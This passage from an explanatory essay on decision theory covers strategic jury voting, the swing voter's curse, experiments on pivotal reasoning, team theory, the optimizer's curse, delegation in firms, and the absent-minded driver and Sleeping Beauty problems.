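| 11 | under 0.001% | 20.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |

When 11 jurors must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other ten vote to convict. Those ten votes are strong evidence of guilt unless the other jurors are also discounting their signals. In equilibrium they do discount them, and jurors with "innocent" signals vote to convict 81% of the time. With three jurors, unanimity still protects innocent defendants better than majority rule does.

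Real jurors are supposed to require more than a better-than-even chance of guilt. If they convict only above 90%, three jurors can safely vote their signals, since Ann's 70% isn't enough and three "guilty" signals give 93%. With five jurors, however, four "guilty" signals and one "innocent" one also give 93%, so the juror with the "innocent" signal is again tempted to ignore it.

### Common interests, discussion and mistrials

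If all members share the same aim, the combination of voting rules that serves it best is an equilibrium. No member can improve on it by changing only their own rule, because an improvement for one would be an improvement for all. So whenever sincere voting would make large majorities reliable, some equilibrium is at least as reliable. The results above therefore don't show that strategic voting makes committees worse.

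For the three jurors, moving from sincere voting to the equilibrium raises the share of correct verdicts from 65.8% to 68.0%, because the extra convictions of guilty defendants outnumber the extra convictions of innocent ones. The unanimity rule is the larger problem, since no combination of votes under it is right more than 70% of the time, the accuracy of a single juror, while majority rule reaches 78.4%. Members still have to find a good equilibrium. Under unanimity, if two jurors always vote to acquit, the third is never pivotal, and nobody has a reason to change. Team theory, the economics of people who share a goal but hold different information, studies this kind of coordination.

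Another reply is that real juries talk before they vote. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) adds discussion and mistrials to the model and finds that jurors can then have good reason to be sincere. If Ann and the others reveal their signals before voting, they all know whether guilt is more likely than not, and they can vote unanimously for the verdict an honest majority would have reached.

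Mistrials change the cases in which a vote is pivotal. Suppose that acquittal also has to be unanimous and that any disagreement leads to a new trial. Ann's vote then matters if both of the others vote to acquit, as well as if both vote to convict. Given her "innocent" signal, the first case has a 37% chance and the second 21%. In the more likely case, voting to convict would replace a well-supported acquittal with a new trial. If the new trial reaches the right verdict with probability v, voting to acquit is better by 0.196 − 0.16v, which is positive for any v, so sincere voting is the best response.

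Discussion helps less when jurors have different standards of proof. Suppose Ann votes to convict only if she thinks the probability of guilt is above 80%, while Ben and Carl need only 50%, and Ben alone has an "innocent" signal. If Ben is honest, Ann puts the probability at 70% and votes to acquit. If he claims to have a "guilty" signal, she puts it at 93% and votes to convict, which is what Ben wants. His lie changes the verdict only if the other two signals are "guilty", so he can reason about being pivotal in the discussion just as he would have in the vote.

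### The swing voter's curse

A committee member sometimes does best by abstaining. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) starts from the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil lease of uncertain value, the winner has probably overestimated it, because everyone else bid less. A careful bidder therefore asks what must be true if her bid wins. In the same way, a careful voter asks what must be true if her vote decides the outcome.

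In their example, a costly reform is worth adopting only if its cost is low. Uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that it is high. At least one voter knows the cost. If the uninformed all vote for the status quo, one of them can be pivotal only when informed people have voted for the reform, which they do only when it is better. Yet if all the uninformed switch to the reform, each would want to switch back.

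Uninformed voters can avoid this problem by abstaining. Suppose there is exactly one informed voter, the other uninformed voters abstain, and a coin breaks ties. An uninformed voter who supports the status quo creates a tie whenever the cost is low, so she causes the wrong choice 5% of the time. If she supports the reform instead, she causes the wrong choice 45% of the time. If she abstains, the informed voter decides alone and the committee always chooses correctly.

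The theory may help explain why people who are already at the polls leave parts of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a proposed constitutional amendment, although amendments came first on the ballot. Other factors, such as a lack of interest in amendments, could also explain the gap. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that, despite heavy abstention, a large electorate in their model almost always elects the candidate that a fully informed one would have elected.

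### What people do in the laboratory

Early experiments seemed to show that people take pivotality into account. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put people in groups of three or six, required either a majority or unanimity, and let some groups deliberate. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own signal pointed to innocence. But contrary to the prediction for larger groups, unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule. This may be because a single mistaken vote to acquit is enough to block a unanimous conviction, so mistakes offset the strategic votes.

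A vote against one's own signal is weak evidence of pivotal reasoning. Esponda and Vespa (2012) point out in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* that someone may vote to convict just to avoid being the one person who sets a defendant free. A subject may also reason well but be wrong about how the others vote.

Their experiment with 237 subjects removed both problems. A computer drew a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls, and the subject voted on its colour along with two programmed voters whose rule the subject knew. If the ball was red, both programmed voters voted red. If it was blue, each independently voted blue with a stated probability. The subject earned $2 if the majority was correct.

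The programmed voters could disagree only if the ball was blue, so the subject should always have voted blue. With seven red balls, three blue ones and a stated probability of 50%, voting blue wins 92.5% of the time and voting red wins 77.5%. Yet 79% of subjects who got no feedback did not consistently vote blue, and neither did 50% of those who saw the result of every round. Most of them voted for the more common colour in the jar, voted for the colour the programmed voters were more likely to choose, or mixed the two approaches.

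Subjects did much better when they saw the other votes first. When new subjects could see that the two programmed voters had disagreed, only 22% failed to infer that the ball was blue. But they rarely thought to imagine such a disagreement when the votes were hidden. After 93 rounds with visible votes, the same subjects had to advise someone who would vote without seeing the other votes, and only 21% gave the right advice throughout.

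Hints hardly helped subjects vote correctly. Half of the subjects who were voting wrongly could correctly say how likely a blue ball was if the programmed voters disagreed, but only one of these 76 people then began to vote correctly. A full explanation raised correct voting from 28% to 57% without feedback and from 52% to 62% with it, but many subjects went back to voting wrongly as soon as the colours were swapped.

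Another version of the experiment suggests that the difficulty extends beyond inferring what others know. The programmed voters no longer saw the ball, at least one of them always voted red, and the subject won if any of the three votes matched the ball's colour. Voting blue therefore guaranteed the prize, but about 64% of subjects didn't do so consistently.

Later work tested whether rewording the question could replace showing participants the other votes. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, review an easier version of the task, in which one programmed voter always votes red and the other always votes for the true colour. About 15% of participants voted correctly in the ordinary presentation, compared with 54% when the question told them that their vote would be used only if the other two disagreed. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing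 Principle*, studied this change of wording in five kinds of problem with 1,164 subjects. Asking people to choose as if the situation in which their choice mattered had arisen improved their choices. Merely pointing out that the choice mattered only in that situation did not significantly improve them.

The failure isn't universal. In *Essays in Experimental Economics*, Ward found that many subjects behaved as pivotal reasoning predicts in several variants of the jury game, but largely failed to in another, perhaps because it required them to interpret counterintuitive strategies. Aina, Amelio and Bruett trace part of the difficulty to people treating hypothetical signals as less informative. Marco Battaglini and colleagues found in experiments on the swing voter's curse that uninformed voters often abstained, as the theory predicts. But deferring to people who know more is also an ordinary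 social norm, so these voters may have reached the right answer without thinking about pivotality.

A chair who wants better votes could therefore ask each member, "If the others were evenly split, how would you vote?" Letting members see earlier votes also helps, but the first voter gets no benefit and later voters may just copy the earlier ones. If the members share an aim, it is easier for them to report their evidence and for the chair to combine it. Ann can then truthfully say "innocent", and no juror has to imagine casting the deciding vote.

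### One's own vote as evidence

People can also make the opposite error of treating their own vote as if it influenced the votes it is evidence about. In a 1984 experiment by the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, students imagined supporting one of two equally large parties in a fictional country. Some read that the election would depend on turnout among party supporters, and others that it would depend on non-aligned voters. The first group saw a closer connection between their own vote and their party's victory and were more willing to vote, although one vote had no more influence on other supporters in their scenario than in the second group's.

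People tend to assume that others share their judgements and choices. *Calling "Gevald"* describes research on this tendency, called social projection, which also appears among supporters of the same party. The assumption can be reasonable. Someone who considers every turnout rate from 0% to 100% equally likely should expect half of similar people to vote. After learning that one of them has voted, she should expect two-thirds of the rest to do so.

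Suppose Ann's party needs more than 500 votes to win and has 1,000 supporters besides her. Ann and the other supporters share a mood, which is equally likely to be eager or listless. Each votes with probability 60% if the mood is eager and 40% if it is listless. Ann doesn't know the mood. Learning that she votes raises the probability of an eager mood, and so of victory, from 50% to 60%, while learning that she stays at home lowers it to 40%. But her vote has almost no causal effect on the chance of victory, because it changes the result only if exactly 500 of the others vote.

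An evidentialist can defend voting by citing this 20-point difference. Supporters who find this reasoning convincing turn out together and win more often than supporters who each see that one vote makes no difference. A causalist replies, as in Newcomb's problem, that Ann's choice reveals the mood of the others without changing it. The tickle defence also applies, because Ann can notice how eager she feels before deciding, and she then learns little more about the others from her vote. This defence is less convincing if the supporters are alike mainly in how they reason, because there may then be no earlier feeling that fully reveals what they will conclude.

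CDT can recommend voting even when one vote is unlikely to matter. If a vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate is worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people, the expected benefit to them is $30,000. That calculation doesn't assume the vote affects anyone else's turnout.

Ann the juror and Ann the party supporter both draw conclusions about other people's votes, but only the juror's reasoning is sound under CDT. In a simultaneous ballot the other jurors' votes don't depend on hers, so she can sort the possible cases by how they vote and choose her vote for the case in which it decides the outcome. The supporter instead adjusts the probabilities of the cases according to her own choice. The adviser in the earlier examples made the same mistake by conditioning on the decision. A juror who relies on her signal alone makes a different mistake by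 leaving out a condition that the causal optimum requires. If the jurors vote aloud in turn, the first one can't treat the later votes as fixed, because her vote may influence them, and she has to count that influence among its effects.

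## What goes wrong when a firm delegates estimates and decisions to different people?

Like jurors, people in a firm often act without knowing what their colleagues know. They may also want different things, but a firm can make poor decisions even when everyone wants the same result.

### A team with one goal

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out team theory in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). Team members share a goal, and each follows a rule that specifies an action for each observation they might make. The problem is to find the combination of rules with the highest expected payoff.

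Suppose two buyers for a shop order the same product without consulting each other. Each has a survey estimating how far demand will exceed its usual level. Extra demand and the two survey errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, with a mean of zero. Both surveys show 90 extra units. A buyer who has seen only one survey should expect 45 extra units, because such a high figure is probably partly error. Someone who had seen both would expect 60.

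Suppose a shop's two buyers each have a survey showing 90 extra units, and each expects customers to want 45. If each orders 45, the shop gets 90. If each orders half of that to allow for the other, it gets 45. The best rule is for each to order a third of their own survey figure, which here is 30. A buyer whose survey shows 90 expects the other survey to show 45 and the other buyer to order 15, so ordering 30 brings the expected total to 45. Because both surveys show 90, the two orders add up to 60, the same total as if each buyer had seen both surveys. Over many seasons, the average squared error is 50% higher than under this rule if each buyer orders the full amount they expect customers to want.

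The estimate of 45 is correct, but each buyer controls only one of the two orders. Each buyer needs to know how much demand the other order will leave unmet. Since the buyers have the same interests, the whole loss comes from estimating the wrong quantity.

Team theorists call a Nash equilibrium among people with the same goal "person-by-person optimal", because no member can improve on it alone. As with the jurors, another combination of rules may still be better. Suppose a factory and a sales department each choose between an old model and a new one, and the firm earns the following profits.

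| | Sales promotes the old model | Sales promotes the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factory makes the old model | 6 | 0 |
| Factory makes the new model | 0 | 10 |

When both departments use the old model, the firm's profit is 6, and either department would reduce it to 0 by switching alone. Each department correctly estimates the effect of its own switch, but the firm controls both choices and could earn 10 by switching both.

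Radner found a condition in 1962 that rules this out. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2014) explains that a person-by-person optimum is also the team's best plan if costs are smooth and strictly convex in the members' actions, and no member's action affects what another observes. The payoff is then like a rounded hill with one peak, whereas the two departments face two separate peaks. On the rounded hill, if no step north, south, east or west goes up, no diagonal step does either.

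The smoothness of the payoff also matters. If one worker makes left shoes and another makes right shoes, neither can increase the number of pairs alone, even if both are making far too few. Radner's earlier *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959) showed by example how to calculate the best rules for some payoffs with sharp edges like this one.

Finding the best rules can otherwise be difficult. Two members with ten possible observations and two possible actions each have about a million combinations of rules. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. The problem is also harder if one member's action changes what another sees, as when one buyer's order changes the stock figures that the next buyer reads. Hans Witsenhausen showed that simple rules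 such as "order a third of the survey figure" may then not be best, even with normally distributed errors and quadratic costs.

### Choosing the highest estimate

A firm can also go wrong when it compares honest estimates from several people. Suppose three analysts each value a different project. All three projects are worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a firm that picks the project with the highest estimate expects, on average, 0.85 more than it gets. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. With 30 projects, the overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

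Picking the highest estimate does no harm if the projects are equally good and the firm has to do one of them, but it does if the firm also uses that estimate to decide whether to do any project. If each project would lose 0.5, the highest estimate would still be 0.35 on average. Two-thirds of the time, at least one estimate would be above zero and the firm would approve a project that loses money.

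The curse is weaker when one project is clearly better than the others. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated what happens when the projects' true values are evenly spaced. If neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the firm picks the best project 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are two standard deviations apart, those figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

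Unlike the error from a common cause, the curse would occur even if every estimate came from a perfect randomised trial, because the firm is more likely to choose a project whose error happens to be positive. More data also reduces the curse. Four times as much data would halve the errors and, if the projects are equally good, the overestimate.

The analysts' estimates are unbiased given the projects' true values, but the firm doesn't know those values when it chooses. It knows the estimates, so it needs the expected value of each project given its estimate. Suppose projects of this kind have an average value m and a variance τ², and an estimate V has an error variance σ². If both distributions are normal, the corrected estimate is

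m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (V − m)

This correction pulls each estimate towards the average, and pulls less reliable estimates more strongly. Suppose such projects are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A thorough study gives an estimate of 4 for project A, with a standard error of 1, and a quick study gives an estimate of 6 for project B, with a standard error of 3. The corrected values are 3.2 for A and about 1.8 for B, so the firm should choose A. If both studies were equally reliable, the correction would lower both estimates but leave B ahead.

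The formula doesn't include the number of competing projects, so separate analysts can correct their own estimates without knowing how many rivals there are. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a firm that tests many different changes needs no further adjustment for selection if the assumed distribution of their values is correct. A firm that tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests does need a further adjustment.

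The hard part in practice is choosing m and τ². Mudd and colleagues at Meta estimated the spread of effects from the company's past experiments, then checked the method on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. The uncorrected estimates differed from the repeat results by 1.280 thousandths on average. The formula above reduced this to 1.121, and a version that makes smaller corrections to extreme results reduced it to 1.012, or 21% below the uncorrected figure. The repeat results contain errors too, so even a perfect correction would have left some difference.

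The problem can be much larger when one model both chooses a policy and predicts its benefits. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied algorithms that assign refugees to cities to raise their chances of finding work. They simulated a case in which no assignment could do better than chance. The usual evaluation method still showed gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% reported in published studies.

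The method fails because the algorithm sends people where the model's predictions are most optimistic, and the same model then estimates how well they will do. Using separate data for the two steps removes errors that arise by chance. But two models with the same simplifications can have the same errors, however much data each has. Of 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on a model in this way.

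The published gains may still be real. Bastani and colleagues report that one of the refugee teams responded to their criticism with a new analysis that doesn't rely on predicted outcomes, and that it did establish gains. If past assignments were random, researchers can do such an analysis by using only the cases in which the old assignment matched the new policy's choice, and giving more weight to those that were less likely to match.

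### Yes men

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993), the employee's pay causes the mismatch. As the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains, a manager wants to know a number, such as the best value for part of a design, and an employee can work to estimate it. If nobody ever observes the true number, the manager can judge the employee's report only by comparing it with the manager's own opinion.

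Suppose the employee's study gives 100 and the manager privately thinks the number is 60. The two estimates are equally reliable, and their errors are independent and normally distributed. Nobody has any other information, except that the employee may have heard a rumour about the manager's opinion, with an error variance twice that of the study. The employee's pay falls with the square of the difference between the number the employee reports and the manager's opinion.

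| What the employee knows about the manager's opinion | Employee's best estimate of the true number | Report with the highest expected pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| A rumour that it is 60 | 90 | 80 |
| That it is exactly 60 | 80 | 60 |

An employee who knows nothing about the manager's opinion does best by being honest, because the best guess of the opinion is also the best guess of the truth. Once the employee hears a rumour about that opinion, the two guesses differ. If the employee knows the opinion exactly, the report contains nothing the manager didn't already know, and the employee has no reason to carry out the study.

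The employee ends up estimating the manager's opinion, while the manager uses the report to choose the design. If the true number eventually became known, the manager could use one of the payment rules for forecasters instead. If it never does, Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay so that its workers report honestly, although they then have less reason to make an effort. He also expects such firms to make more decisions centrally.

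### A biased adviser

An adviser may also care about the decision itself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such an adviser can convey when nobody can check the advice and the adviser's pay doesn't depend on it.

Suppose a division manager knows the best capacity for a new factory. The director, who chooses the capacity, knows only that the best capacity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Her loss is the square of the difference between her choice and the best capacity. The manager's loss has the same form, except that he always wants 10 more than is best for the firm.

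The manager won't report the exact figure honestly. If the director believed his reports, he would add 10 to the true figure, and if she subtracted 10 to compensate, he would add 20. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium an adviser in this position reveals only which of several intervals contains the true figure.

In this example, the manager can say whether the best capacity is above or below 30. The director chooses the middle of the reported interval, which is 15 after a low report and 65 after a high one. If the best capacity is exactly 30, the manager wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which report he gives. He prefers to give the low report when the best capacity is below 30 and the high one when it is above. With more intervals, each is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. The manager can therefore be more precise about low figures,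 which go against his preference for a large factory.

The director could instead let the manager decide. The manager would always choose 10 too much, giving a squared error of 100. The table compares this with the most informative advice possible.

| Manager's bias | Intervals he can distinguish | Average squared error if the director decides after his advice | Squared error if he decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
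| 5 | 3 | 159 | 25 |
| 10 | 2 | 308 | 100 |
| 20 | 2 | 608 | 400 |
| 25 | 1 | 833 | 625 |
| 30 | 1 | 833 | 900 |

An adviser who can distinguish only one interval conveys nothing, but delegation is still better until the bias reaches about 29, because a moderately biased but informed decision is better than an unbiased guess. More generally, *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that a director should delegate to a better-informed manager unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to her uncertainty.

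In this model, the director asks the right question and the manager knows the answer, so all of the loss comes from their different interests. When the manager only advises, he has to estimate how the director will react to each report, and the director ends up deciding without much of what the manager knows. If the director lets him decide instead, the firm uses everything he knows but builds too large a factory.

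Delegation works only if the director can't change the decision afterwards. If the manager chose a capacity of 50, the director would know that 40 was best and would want to reduce it. The manager would expect this and exaggerate, so the choice would again be only advice. Dessein finds that even keeping a veto usually makes the director worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme.

### Recommending what will be approved

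The director's power to reject every project can distort the manager's advice even when they rank the projects the same way. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies a manager who shares the director's view of every project but gains nothing if the director rejects them all and uses the money elsewhere.

Suppose a warehouse is worth 4 or 8 with equal probability. A new product is worth 12 with probability 1/4 and 3 otherwise, independently of the warehouse. Only the manager knows the actual values. The director can also keep the money, which is worth 7 to the director and nothing to the manager.

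The warehouse is worth 6 on average and the product 5.25. But an honest manager would recommend the product only when it was worth 12, and the warehouse whenever the product was worth 3. The director would therefore value a recommended warehouse at 6 and refuse it.

In equilibrium, when the warehouse is worth 4 and the product only 3, the manager recommends the product two-thirds of the time. The warehouses he recommends are then worth 7 on average, and the director approves three-quarters of them. She approves every recommended product, since these are worth 7.5 on average. The firm therefore sometimes launches a product worth 3 when the manager and the director would both have preferred a warehouse worth 4.

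The director correctly takes the manager's recommendation into account when she judges what a project is worth. The manager knows what each project is worth, but he also estimates which one she will approve. The distortion arises because they have different interests in keeping the money, so a better forecast of either project's value wouldn't remove it.

### Who finds out the facts?

A manager has less reason to investigate if he expects the director to overrule him, so we can no longer assume that he knows the facts regardless of who decides. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager can have real authority without formal authority when the director hasn't studied the options, because she may approve whatever he proposes rather than risk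 choosing something much worse herself.

Suppose a director has a 50% chance of learning which project is best for the firm. That project is worth 1 to the firm and 0.5 on average to a manager, who can investigate too. The manager has a probability e of finding the project he likes best, at a personal cost of e²/2. His preferred project is worth 1 to him and 0.9 on average to the firm. If neither learns anything, the firm does nothing.

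- If the director has the final say, the manager's investigation matters only when she learns nothing. He chooses e = 0.5, and the firm expects 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725.
- If the manager has the final say, he gets 1 by finding his preferred project and otherwise expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from the director's suggestions. He chooses e = 0.75, and the firm expects 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80.

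Delegation is therefore better for the firm here because it encourages the manager to investigate. If his preferred project were worth only 0.6 to the firm, delegation would bring in 0.575, compared with 0.65 if the director kept control. If the two always preferred the same project, it wouldn't matter who had the final say. The loss again comes from differing interests, because the manager estimates which project is best for himself rather than for the firm.

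Aghion and Tirole expect directors to keep decisions they already understand well, because the manager's investigation then adds little. They also find that a manager whose interests differ sharply from the director's may withhold facts that would help her investigate, because she would use them to overrule him more often. If he has the final say, he is happy to share those facts, since she can only make suggestions.

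In *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024), the director's involvement can motivate an employee rather than discourage effort if the director's work makes the employee's own work more useful. Delegating the decision can then reduce motivation.

### Evidence from the field

Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, ran an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. Shifting authority from monitors to the officers reduced the prices they paid by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay for the officers had little effect unless the monitor approved purchases promptly.

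The results for hiring are more mixed. *The Trade-Offs of Letting Local Managers Make Hiring Decisions* describes a 12-month experiment at a Chinese firm with 111 shops. Letting shop managers, instead of the human resources department at headquarters, hire staff raised sales per shop by about 7–8%. The results were better where the managers' incentives were closer to the firm's, as the models of delegation predict, and where managers were less busy. But the new employees' productivity varied more, and some shops did worse.

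At a US retail chain, by contrast, centralised hiring had no average effect on sales or on how long employees stayed. One of the researchers, Deller, told Knowledge at Wharton that the effect depended on each shop's circumstances.

Local knowledge can also be less useful than managers believe. *Discretion in Hiring* compares managers who chose from similar applicants and had their job test results. Managers who appeared to overrule the test more often ended up with worse employees on average. If they had mainly used good private information, their hires should have been better. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

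*The Impacts of Managerial Autonomy on Firm Outcomes* (2024) studies a natural experiment at Indian state-owned companies whose results seem to contradict the prediction that delegation works best when interests are close. Giving managers more control over strategic decisions increased value added, and the gains were larger where managers' incentives had conflicted more with the government's. But the government had other aims too, and the managers also provided less employee housing and charged higher markups, so the government may have been worse off even where the companies produced more.

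## What changes when copies of the same part act in several places?

People in a firm usually know which position they hold. A program that runs several times during one task may lack information about which run it is on, and a person who forgets what he has already done may not know which step he has reached. Each run of the program, or the person at each step, then has to choose without that information, and the choice will probably be the same each time.

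### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) introduced the standard example. A driver in a bar is planning his trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

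He therefore can't plan to do different things at the two exits. Always leaving is worth 0, and always driving on is worth 1. He does better by choosing at random. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. John Isbell showed in 1957 that a single decision maker who never faces two choices they can't tell apart in one run can't do better by randomising than by following the best fixed plan.

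Now suppose the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under his plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he gives being at the first exit a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he assumes that he is setting p for this exit and for any later one, his expected payoff is

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (p + 4(1 − p)) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3. But a driver who uses 1/3 at both exits gets only 1 on average. His reasoning led him to abandon a better plan even though he learned nothing on the way, since he always knew he would reach an exit.

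The mistake is double counting. The belief of 3/5 already counts a trip that reaches both exits twice, once for each exit. If the driver also treats each choice as setting what he does at both exits, he counts the benefit of leaving at the second exit once while planning at the first and again on reaching the second. Revising his beliefs to fit the new plan doesn't correct the error. If he keeps adjusting each to the other, he settles on driving on with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

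### One exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. In their analysis, the driver controls only the exit where he is and takes his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, for example at a 2/3 probability of driving on.

- Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- Driving on now is worth 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

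The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test if the driver can randomise. (The figure of 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because it still counts trips with two exits twice, and those trips go better. In Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, the two economists report a consequence that Grove and Halpern noticed. Once on the road, the driver would refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop, although he would have thought it fair in the bar.)

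Bad plans can also pass the test. Suppose the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and driving past both is worth 2. The best plan is to always drive on. But a driver who always leaves has no reason to change. He knows he is at the first exit, and if he drove on this once, he would leave at the next exit and get 0.

Even the worst plan, driving on with probability 1/4, passes the test. The plan is worth only 0.875, but under it leaving and driving on are each worth 0.8 at an exit. The test checks only whether the plan's value slopes up or down as the probability changes, and the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The factory and the sales department that both stuck with the old model had a similar problem.

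Someone therefore has to compare whole plans, as the driver did in the bar. In his post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't simply remember that plan, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. That seems right whenever it is feasible, but *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that finding the best strategy is computationally hard even for a single player who forgets things.

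If the driver can't randomise, the one-exit test rejects both of his plans, even though always driving on is better than always leaving. If he always drives on, he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 and driving on is worth 1. If he always leaves, he must be at the first exit, so driving on once would get him home.

### Choosing an action or a policy

Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that the driver must treat his choice at the other exit as fixed. He will face identical circumstances there, so they ask why he should assume that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do there. This is the disagreement between CDT and EDT. A causalist can ignore the connection because leaving at one exit doesn't cause the driver to leave at the other, while an evidentialist treats the choice as evidence about both.

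An evidentialist driver would therefore compare policies, and his choice depends on how he counts trips. If he counts each trip once, the average payoff is 4p − 3p², and he chooses p = 2/3. If he counts a trip once for every exit he reaches, the average payoff is (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at p ≈ 0.53, as a commenter on Wei Dai's post worked out.

| How the driver chooses | Probability of driving on | Average payoff per trip |
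| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares policies, counting each trip once | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Compares policies, counting a trip once per exit reached | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Sets both exits, revising until plan and beliefs agree | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Sets both exits once, starting from the best plan | 1/3 | 1.00 |

The distinction between actions and policies also matters for agents with perfect memories. Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter found in 2015 that EDT has two natural extensions to a sequence of decisions, while CDT has only one. An EDT agent can condition on its next action or on its whole policy, and the policy may carry evidence that a single action doesn't. CDT treats choices as imposed from outside, so they carry no such evidence, and it gives the same answer whether the whole policy is imposed at once or one action at a time.

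In the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor opens the opaque box before the agent chooses, an evidentialist who sees the million and conditions on the next action takes both boxes. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time about which policy an agent has, an evidentialist who conditions on the policy before the box opens chooses the policy of taking only that box, whatever it contains.

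### Beliefs about which copy one is

The driver's belief about which exit he has reached resembles one that arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, "thirders" say she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of wakings would follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing about the coin.

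The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that which belief is safe to bet on depends on the decision theory used with it. Suppose a bookmaker offers Beauty the same bet at every waking. Bet A wins $10 if the coin landed tails and loses $30 if it landed heads. Bet B wins $11 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Accepting A every time loses $5 on average, because tails brings two wins of $10 and heads brings one loss of $30. Accepting B every time loses $4.50 on average.

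A causalist counts only the present bet. An evidentialist who accepts now expects to accept at the other waking too, and so counts two bets after tails.

| Beauty's belief and theory | Her estimate for bet A | Her estimate for bet B | Bad bet accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thirder with CDT | −$3.33 | −$3.00 | None |
| Halfer with EDT | −$5.00 | −$4.50 | None |
| Thirder with EDT | +$3.33 | −$9.67 | A |
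| Halfer with CDT | −$10.00 | +$0.50 | B |

The evidentialist thirder counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the stakes, while the causalist halfer doesn't count it at all. A bookmaker can exploit either mistake to guarantee that Beauty loses money. For example, if she is an evidentialist thirder who takes bet A, and she also accepts a fair bet on Sunday that wins $25 on heads and loses $25 on tails, she ends up $5 poorer however the coin lands. Piccione and Rubinstein had already used a smaller version of bet B in 1997 to show what can happen to a decision maker with halfer beliefs.

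*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) extends the two safe combinations to a broad class of problems. It proves that both combinations accept the same strategies whenever no run includes two choices that the agent can't tell apart. The driver's run does include two such choices, so the combinations can differ there. In the version where driving past both exits is worth 2, CDT with thirder beliefs accepts always leaving, while EDT with halfer beliefs compares policies and chooses to drive on.

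Stuart Armstrong's "anthropic decision theory" avoids assigning a probability to being a particular copy. Each copy chooses as if deciding for all of them, and what they choose depends on how they combine the results. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She should pay up to 67 cents if she values the total over all her wakings, but only up to 50 cents if she values the average per waking. So her bets can look like those of a thirder or a halfer without revealing any belief about which waking this is.

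The philosophical question of what Beauty should believe remains open, but Armstrong's approach seems sufficient for designing a firm or a piece of software, because the designer usually knows whether the payoffs add up.

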